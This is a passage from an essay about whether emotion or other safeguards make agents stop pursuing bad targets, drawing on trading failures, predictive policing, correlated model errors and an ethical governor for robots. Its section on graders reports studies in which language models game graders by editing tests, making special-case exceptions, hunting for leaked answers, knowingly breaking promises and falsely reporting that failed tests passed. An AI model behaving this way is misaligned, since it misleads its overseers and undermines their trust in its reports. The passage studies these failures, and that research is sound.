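Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the loss. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, one of the company's systems sent a group of them 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so the episode is weak evidence about what alarm would have achieved.

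After the market opened, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their screen did not show the limit, and nothing stopped the trading automatically when the account exceeded it. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. Technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

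Knight's staff were presumably alarmed by then, though the SEC's order does not describe how anyone felt. Alarm may have made them act quickly, but it gave them no information about the cause. They would have lost less money by disconnecting the router first and investigating afterwards, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure, without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

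### Patrols that follow their own records

Knight's error was obvious within minutes because it appeared as billions of dollars in the wrong account. In policing, however, a bad stand-in can produce records that seem to confirm it. To prevent crime, some police departments use software that forecasts where it will happen from records of where it happened before. But the software can learn only from crimes the police know about, and these depend partly on where officers have been looking.

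*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. The estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But two areas, home mostly to poorer and non-white residents, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a leading maker of such software, on the police records for every day of 2011. If police had followed its forecasts, black people would have experienced targeted policing about twice as often as white people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. In a further simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. The forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places the software had already picked.

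This was a simulation, and Oakland's police turned down the software, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. The survey measured drug use, whereas police may concentrate on street dealing, which could be less evenly spread. That might explain part of the gap between the survey and the arrests, but probably not all of a 200-fold difference.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop mathematically as an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day somebody draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. A district that nobody visits gains no balls, however much crime it has.

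Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in North and 40 in South because they used to patrol North more. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crimes sends 60 of the next 100 to North. If every patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime, the patrols will find about six crimes in North and four in South. The records now stand at 66 and 44, which is still 60% in North. Chance will shift the share a little, but the software never detects that the districts have equal crime.

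If crime rates differ even slightly, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to one district. But this can take a very long time. If each district started with 100 recorded crimes and the software kept every record, the district with the 11% rate would typically still receive only two-thirds of the patrols after 300,000 recorded crimes.

Discarding old records speeds this up. With 100 patrols a day and a 1% daily chance of discarding each record, the second district would typically be getting 90% of patrols after six or seven years. Bigger differences in crime also speed it up. In a simulation with the two Oakland districts that had the most recorded drug crime, the busier one deserved 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 days the model moved towards sending all of them there.

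Crime reports from residents reduce the problem, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. If the Oakland model gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the formula in the paper would send about 60% of patrols to the busier district, fairly close to the correct share. But the formula assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably. Reports also help less with drug offences, which often have no victim to call the police.

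No one has to feel uneasy to notice or correct this problem. Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction: discard some of the crimes that patrols discover, and a larger share in the district that gets more patrols. In the example, the software would keep 40% of the six crimes in North and 60% of the four in South. That makes 2.4 in each, so the records would gradually even out. A police analyst could also see the problem by dividing crimes by patrols, since six out of 60 is the same rate as four out of 40.

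Human analysts working from the same kind of data have often produced unequal policing too, as Lum and Isaac point out. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a field trial in Los Angeles in which patrols followed either PredPol's forecasts or those of police analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts on that measure, but both could have been biased in the same direction.

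Such tools are less popular than they were. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and its maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which is best known for gunshot detectors but also had its own patrol-planning software, took over some of Geolitica's staff and technology. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen.

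### Agents that please the grader

Unlike Knight's router and the patrol software, language models often have a representation of what their makers want, which makes their failures harder to explain. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic *grader* scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In programming, the grader typically runs a set of tests. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the job the score is supposed to measure, as in Sonnet 4.5's trick with the test data.

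In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models programming problems in an environment that contained no leaked answers. Nearly every model looked for them anyway, for instance by searching the project's history for someone else's fix. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned the shortcut in training environments where such searches worked.

A model can learn one such trick without generally acting to raise its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for a broader tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a model that acts to help its user and one that acts to get a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping the user.

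The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of the same model on many invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The conflict between grader and leadership matters because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that everyone else liked it too.

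An earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run both had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool. They could not finish the task without it.

| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

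The later version broke fewer promises than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply more dishonest. Its behaviour depended much more on the grader. Before it had seen any invented documents, it already broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, so the big change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, it described its plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead, so it had in some way detected the problem but did not stop.

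The measure was also higher, as expected, for two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Højmark and colleagues tested them on a harmless choice between two ways of writing a list in code. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

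The o3 versions came from a single training run and received no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the o3 that the public used. Most of the tasks were also short. Even so, the change during training is worrying, because the model became less reliably honest as it did better on the grader's tests.

### One sentence about priorities

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) offers better evidence about what makes an agent give up on a bad target. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the function had to recognise palindromes regardless of capitals and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

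Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%, either by editing the tests or by making a special exception for the contradictory case. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it in only 27% of runs. The researchers also tried threatening to shut a model down, telling it that it had failed repeatedly, and telling it that a human auditor would review every change. None of these had an effect that held up after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

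Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. With this sentence added, the models did not cheat in any of the 280 runs. These included runs by two further models that had previously cheated 69% and 100% of the time.

The original instructions were partly to blame. They required the agent to follow the specification but also made passing every test a condition of acceptance, and no honest solution could satisfy both. Making an exception for one test is a defensible reading of such instructions, though concealing it is not. The models had already detected the conflict, and the extra sentence specified which requirement took priority. It did not make them obviously more hesitant.

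*Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks and found that they often pursued a goal even when it was unsafe or impossible. Prompting them to consider the context or reflect on their actions helped only a little. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained for long tasks often kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

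Removing distress may not make an agent stop either. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activity of Qwen3.6-27B that tracked how badly a task was going. On one impossible programming task, the model cheated in 97% of runs. Steering it moderately away from "going badly" reduced this to 39%, but in the runs without cheating, the model kept submitting honest repairs until it reached the limit on attempts. It should have reported that the task was impossible. Stronger steering eliminated the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

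### What people do with a bad target

American soldiers in Vietnam felt fear, doubt and pity, but many still worked toward a bad target, a high body count. Their commanders counted bodies because they wanted to inflict losses faster than the enemy could replace them. An officer's career could benefit from a high count or suffer from a low one.

From December 1968 to May 1969, the US Ninth Infantry Division reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters in an operation in the Mekong Delta, but it recovered only 748 weapons. The gap was a strong sign that many of the dead were not fighters, although some fighters may have been unarmed and comrades may have taken some weapons away. An internal Army inquiry later estimated that civilian casualties may have reached 5,000 to 7,000.

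Many senior officers understood that the body count was a bad measure of progress. The retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam for his book *The War Managers* (1977). 61% said that units often inflated the count, and only 2% considered it a valid way to measure progress. The counting continued despite their doubts, partly because anyone who refused to take part risked his career.

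In 1970 a sergeant wrote to General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, that pressure for a high body count had led the division to kill civilians on a huge scale. He presumably wrote out of conscience, and may well have left the letter unsigned out of fear.

Fear can lead people to hide mistakes in less violent work too. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Units with more approachable managers had more recorded errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. The sample was small, and some of those units may really have made more mistakes. But the explanation is plausible, since a nurse who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet, and the hospital can't fix the cause of an error it doesn't know about.

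Defenders of emotion can rightly answer that the sergeant did at least write and that Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter at My Lai, while a machine that simply maximised the body count would have done neither. But an agent without fear for its career would also have had one less reason to inflate the count. It might still have inflated it, because a model that tracks its grader as closely as the later o3 might report whatever number its commanders rewarded.

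### Separating hesitation from knowledge of the aim

None of these cases shows whether people stop because they hesitate or because they know what their instructions are for. An experiment could test the two separately by giving tasks with faulty instructions to four groups of agents: one that hesitates, one that knows what the instructions are for, one that does both, and one that does neither.

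The researchers could produce hesitation by making an agent pause and list possible problems before any step it cannot undo, or by steering it towards the negative emotions that made Mythos Preview less likely to take destructive actions. They would supply the aim by explaining what the result is for. In the palindrome task, they might say that teachers will use the function to check sentences their pupils have written. Unlike Ozer and Nti, they should not say which instruction takes priority, because an agent could obey that sentence without understanding the purpose. The other groups would get the same extra time and irrelevant text of the same length.

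The invented figures below give the share of faulty tasks on which agents would stop and report the problem under three explanations.

| What makes agents stop | Neither | Hesitation only | Aim only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Knowledge of the aim | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the combination | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |

Knight's router probably fits the second row. If it still could not detect when an order was complete, pausing after every 1,000 trades would only have slowed the losses. A working counter would have stopped it without those pauses.

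The researchers would also need to give the agents tasks with sound instructions. If hesitation made the agents stop on 60% of both the faulty and the sound tasks, they would be stopping more often without getting better at recognising bad instructions. The researchers could give the same tasks to people, after making some of them anxious about mistakes.

Half of each group should lose points or money for stopping. The generals who doubted the body count and the o3 version that recognised its own deception both carried on, so an agent may need both the knowledge that something is wrong and a reason to act on it. If agents in the "both" group stopped when there was no penalty but carried on when there was one, the remedy would be to change how their makers reward them rather than to make them more hesitant or better informed.

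## Do copies of one system fail together?

An agent that doesn't stop by itself does more harm if a thousand others are making the same mistake at once. Scharre worries about fleets because he expects machines to make the same errors as one another more often than people do. Whether he is right depends partly on why systems fail together, which could be for at least three reasons.

Suppose forty guard robots at different checkpoints all fire on the same harmless model of van. They may be copies of one program with a single flaw, which one update could repair. They may instead come from four rival manufacturers that trained their software on similar photographs, few of which showed that van. Buying from a fifth manufacturer won't help much if it used the same photographs. Or each robot may raise its threat score when its neighbour does, so that one false alarm spreads from robot to robot.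 In that case there may be no faulty code to find, because robots that react to one another can fail together even when each works as its designers intended.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared flaws through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

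*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

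Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. In 704 of those cases at least three failed together, when fewer than one such case would be expected.

Voting would still have been worthwhile. The average program failed about 700 times in the million cases. Based on the published counts, three programs picked at random would have lacked a correct majority about 37 times, or one-nineteenth as often as a single program failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about one.

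The students made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. They had not copied from each other, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. One error-prone part was checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. Programs from both universities shared faults, including the one by the student with the most experience of such systems.

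About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that testing removes one programmer's slips, such as typing the wrong variable, more easily than mistakes that come from a common misconception. The remaining faults would then be the ones programmers tend to share.

These were short programs written by students, so the result may not carry over to large commercial systems. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused these critics of describing it inaccurately. The original paper claimed only that the method may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it never works. The high cost of writing every program several times also held the method back, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026)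 notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Several language models are safer than one only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

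Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by only about two percentage points, while raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation raised it by more than five.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who got the same question wrong would also tend to choose the same option, and the study had no human comparison group. The measure is also of little use for robots that can only fire or hold fire, since two that are both wrong about a car have necessarily made the same mistake. The important measure for these robots is how often they are wrong about the same cars.

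In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, adjusting for accuracy, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A model judging other models' answers tended to favour models similar to itself. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest this can happen because a judge that would give the same wrong answer itself marks that answer as correct. Their judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves. An organisation that uses one model to check another may therefore miss the errors that the two share.

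A made-up test shows how better models can make more similar mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 four-choice questions have a wrong answer so tempting that every model picks it. On the other 950, the models make mistakes independently, and each mistake is a random choice among the wrong answers.

| | Two weaker models, wrong on 40% of the other questions | Two better models, wrong on 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
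| Questions both get wrong | 202 | about 60 |
| Questions on which both give the same wrong answer | 101 | 53 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 50% | 89% |

The better models agree far more when they are wrong, but only because most of the mistakes they didn't share have gone. They share fewer errors in total. Knight and Leveson suspected that testing works the same way, removing the unusual faults first.

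Real models may also tend toward the same wrong answers because their developers train them on much of the same web text with similar methods. Some of the agreement may not be error, because both leaderboards draw on a set of questions whose official answers are sometimes wrong. When two models answer such a question correctly, both are marked wrong.

### Does a second opinion help?

A more direct measure is how often two models both accept the same false claim, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call false agreement. It depends on how often each model accepts false claims (*p*₁ and *p*₂) and on the correlation between their errors (ρ):

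false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both will accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Cutting both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it more, to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found, in tests of 15 models from five families, that pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates of false agreement for individual pairs ranged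 from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer who wants a second opinion would do better to check a model's accuracy than to pick one from a different company.

Adding more models has limits too. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much independent information as two. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because nobody knew beforehand which model would do best. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. In the Colombian test, however, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

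### The losses of August 2007

In financial markets, unlike in these tests, each program's trades change the prices that the others respond to. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds reported record losses. These funds used statistical models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against, a balance that should have protected them if the whole market fell. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

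Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a typical strategy of this kind and proposed that one fund's forced sale had set off the rest. Khandani and Lo (2011) then used data on individual transactions to work out the timing:

1. Funds reduced their holdings and debts throughout July and the first week of August.
2. On 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 in the morning, someone appears to have closed a portfolio quickly.
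3. A longer sale began when the market opened on 6 August and lasted until 1 p.m. It started with shares in financial companies.
4. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it holds and buying back the ones it has bet against. This moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds had to cut their positions too.
5. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew some of their money, so there was less to absorb further sales.

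On 10 August the strategies recovered sharply.

This kind of spread is much faster when funds borrow. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and $600 million of positions. If those positions lose 5%, the fund loses $30 million and has $70 million of its own money left. To get back to six dollars of positions for each dollar of its own, it has to close $150 million of them, which hurts the next fund.

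The funds did not all run the same software, but they held similar positions because they used similar methods on similar data. Each fund's sales then affected the others, so a fund could have had to sell even if it had valued every share correctly.

The explanation is a hypothesis, since Khandani and Lo inferred the original sale from prices and trades and did not identify the seller. The rebound supports it, because prices would probably have stayed down if bad news about the companies had caused the losses. Market data cannot show whether the managers were afraid, but a lender's demand for more collateral can force even a calm manager to sell.

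### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The market was already down that day amid worries about Greek government debt. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The report starts with a mutual-fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index.

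1. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell many times a second, took some of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 again, and the price dropped by about 3% as they and others sold.
3. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster, although other investors had not yet absorbed what it had already sold.
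4. From 2:45:13 the high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, while the program carried on selling until about 2:51.

The same company had made a similar sale some months earlier, using a mixture of manual trading and software that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with 20 minutes this time. A worried human trader would probably have slowed down as the price collapsed, but so would a program with a price limit.

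Trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading software had stopped automatically after the sudden fall, and people had to decide whether to restart it. Some wondered whether the prices were data errors, and others feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many withdrew, and with few genuine offers left, some shares sold for a cent or less and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

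Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined E-Mini trades on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They measured how the holdings of the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts moved with prices each second, and found that the pattern did not change when prices collapsed. Together, these traders had never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and they held no more during the crash, when one seller was trying to sell 75,000. The software did not panic, but its usual trading was not enough to stop the fall.

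The sell program was not the only cause. It sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, less than half of long-term sellers' combined net sales of at least 80,000. US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, and argued that his fake sell orders had contributed to the crash. The episode is still good evidence that programs with different owners, code and purposes can fail together because they respond to each other. Human fear made the second stage worse, but people also ended it by checking their data and buying again.

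### AI traders that ignore the crowd

If AI traders copied one another, such crashes might become more common. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), by two US Federal Reserve economists, found the opposite using a laboratory game that 32 finance professionals in London had played in an earlier study. In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader who herds ignores the hint and follows the earlier trades.

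Four language models played two versions of the game. In one, the price fully reflected earlier trades. In the other, the price adjusted slowly, so following the crowd could sometimes be profitable.

| | Professionals | Language models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Price fully reflects trades: followed the hint | 46% | 61% |
| Price fully reflects trades: traded the same way whatever the hint | 19% | 9% |
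| Price adjusts slowly: followed the hint | 51% | 97% |
| Price adjusts slowly: traded the same way whatever the hint | 12% | 0% |

The models never herded in either version, and the 9% were all trades against the crowd. This is evidence that AI traders might produce fewer of the bubbles that grow because investors copy each other. But the result depended on the instructions. The models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow version after Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable.

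The same experiment, however, contains some clear examples of shared errors. The models often calculated the asset's value from the hint alone, ignoring what earlier trades had revealed. One agent with a bad hint bought the asset at 15.52, reasoning that it was still worth 30 on average because the hint had a 30% chance of being wrong. But the low price already reflected other traders' bad hints. Given those and the agent's own hint, the asset was worth only about 7. In another round, every agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to trade at a price of 30 after a bad hint. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 16, so they should all have sold.

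The hints were originally white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee made red good and green bad, and explained this in the instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. A market full of Claude 3.5 Sonnet copies would have moved the wrong way even if none of them followed the others.

Avoiding the crowd protects a market only if traders have different information and judge it differently. In the game, each hint was a separate draw. If 100 traders follow 100 independent hints, about 70 will be right, and a majority will almost never be wrong. If they all follow one hint, all 100 will be wrong 30% of the time, even though nobody is herding. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu points out that nearly all the information available to AI systems is public,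 so it is unclear what their "private" hints would be outside the laboratory. Hansen and Lee say they did not study what happens when many traders use the same model.

Results from other experiments are mixed. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders mostly kept prices near the asset's true value, but their portfolio values ended up more similar than those of human traders. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes AI traders that expected recent price movements to continue, as many human investors do. Traders who all extrapolate from the same price rise will buy together, even if they cannot see one another's orders. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that different language models trade very differently and suggests that earlier, more reassuring results may reflect the small range of models tested. A mixed market might therefore be safer than one dominated by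 a single model, but the funds of 2007 traded alike even though their managers thought they were following their own strategies.

### What the record shows about weapons and policing

The documented cases in weapons involve ordinary software. The timing error behind the missed Scud at Dhahran came from the Patriot's software rather than from damage to one computer, and the F-22s that crossed the International Date Line all failed on the same flight. The idea that a fleet of AI weapons could wrongly attack in many places at once is still a forecast.

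*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) attributes the loss of a British Tornado in 2003 to one battery's identification system, and warns that a similar failure today would recur in every unit running the same AI model. Its detailed example, in which software labels an allied convoy hostile with 92% confidence, is hypothetical.

The contrast is too sharp, because other batteries presumably used the same overly broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Most of them never had a friendly aircraft with a faulty identification signal fly towards them in a way that met those criteria. Copies of a flawed system fail on the same day only if something triggers the flaw in all of them that day. A change of date, a software update or a new enemy decoy can do this.

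A central system could also spread one error across many attacks. In Maven's case, the Minab investigation is unpublished, so nobody outside it can tell whether other targets that day came from equally outdated records.

There is good evidence that different companies' facial-recognition products share weaknesses. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms in a US government study and found that many produced more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for white ones. Some algorithms developed in China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that training data was part of the cause. A police department that checked one company's match against another's could therefore repeat the error.

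These errors would usually occur on different days, so a daily count might look steady even though the harm could fall repeatedly on the same people. If many departments used one system, an innocent man whose face it confused with a suspect's might be flagged in several cities. That is also a forecast, but a simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how the same thing can happen in hiring. Twenty simulated firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, under 1% would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% may not all be error.

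Copies of one program do not always make the same mistakes. Two cities with the same patrol software would get different forecasts, because each city's forecasts come from its own crime records. Both would have the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues describe, but it could lead them to over-patrol different kinds of district.

### Panic spreads too, and software is easier to repair

Human panic spreads too. In 2010, frightened traders withdrew from the market together. A bank run can ruin a sound bank because each customer fears that the others will withdraw their money first.

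But panic spreads only when people see the queue outside the bank or hear someone shout about an F-14, and some of them don't believe it. Copies of a program can fail together without any contact, because they share the same flaws. Cutting the radio link between two guard posts might contain a human panic, but it wouldn't fix a flaw in the program that both posts run. Programs that react to each other's actions, like the trading programs in the Flash Crash, can share flaws and also spread failures to each other.

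The other defence is that one correction can repair every copy. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in their 21 faulty programs, and someone had to correct each fault separately. People are even harder to correct. The Army's ethics training had to reach every soldier in small groups, and it still did not end the misconduct.

How much a quick correction helps depends on how suddenly the flaw takes effect. Suppose 1,000 guards share a bad habit that leads to one wrongful shooting a day among them. If retraining them takes 100 days, there will be about 100 shootings. If 1,000 robots had the same flaw and an engineer could correct it in two days, there would be about two. But if the flaw made every robot fire at midnight on the same date, there would be 1,000 shootings before anyone had started to correct it.

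An update can also make copies fail together. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. The company withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and people had to repair them by hand. Knight Capital's staff also spread a fault to seven more servers while trying to correct it.

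### Records that could settle it

Kirilenko and colleagues could follow more than 15,000 trading accounts, but their records did not show which ones used the same software. If firms recorded the model, its version and its instructions for each trade, researchers could compare accounts in the first moments after a news report, before any orders could influence the others. Shared judgement would be the likelier explanation if accounts using the same model already traded more alike than the rest, while contagion would be likelier if they did so only after each other's trades became visible.

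Hansen and Lee's game could test this more cleanly with a few changes. Groups of people, groups of identical models and groups of different models would play it. In half the groups of each kind, traders would get independent hints, and in the other half they would all get the same hint. Half the groups would see earlier trades and half would not, with prices fixed so that they did not reveal the trades. The test would compare how many traders are wrong in the worst rounds, since an average would hide the rare rounds in which nearly everyone fails.

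For weapons and police software, the most useful records would show which version was in use at each place and time, and how long each fault took to find and repair. Police departments rarely adopt a product on the same day, so researchers could test whether mistakes in different cities became more alike as each city switched, compared with cities that had not switched. They would also need to check whether the mistakes repeatedly involved the same people, which daily totals would not show.

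Often nobody knows the right answer, particularly in war. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to detect some shared errors without it, by giving two systems pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both systems accept both claims, they must share an error. In their tests, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. It misses cases in which both systems accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it can establish a minimum number of shared errors in a fleet but cannot show that there are none.

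## Can other safeguards do the work of emotion?

Defenders of emotion say it produces restraint, alarm, doubt and refusal. Scharre adds that because people differ, they don't all fail at once. If engineers can get the same results by other means, an agent without emotion loses little. Engineers have tried most of the obvious substitutes, on simulated drones, stock exchanges and coding assistants.

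### A governor for restraint

Arkin's *ethical governor* takes its name from the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. It stands between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the robot's weapons. As Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it, the governor runs four checks before a shot:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
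2. Does any prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement apply?
3. Do the mission's orders require the robot to attack this target? Permission alone is not enough.
4. Which weapon, aim and position would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, and is that much harm acceptable given the target's importance?

If any check fails, the governor blocks the shot. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, inside an area where it had orders to attack. The governor stopped it from firing because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. The scenario was based on a real event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The software therefore reproduced a decision that people had already made, using a rule its programmers had written.

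A rule like this doesn't weaken when a friend dies, as pity may. But the simulation shows only that the logic works when the robot's information is correct. Arkin and colleagues assumed that the robot could tell fighters from civilians, and conceded that in most situations no machine yet could. If the robot mistakes a farmer in an open field for an insurgent, no prohibition applies and its orders may require it to shoot. As Heller pointed out, compassion for civilians wouldn't save the farmer either, though a reluctance to kill anyone might.

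Arkin and colleagues reply that a robot that obeys the laws of war does show compassion, because lawmakers wrote compassion into those laws. This covers only the compassion that the law requires. British soldiers at Anzio went further when they spared a German who was enjoying the sun. A governor with orders to attack enemy soldiers would have allowed the shot.

The governor may also add a weakness. An enemy who works out its rules can camp where they forbid attacks, such as in cemeteries. An enemy can exploit the rules human soldiers follow too, but software applies its rules identically every time, so the enemy can rely on them.

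### Guilt as a number

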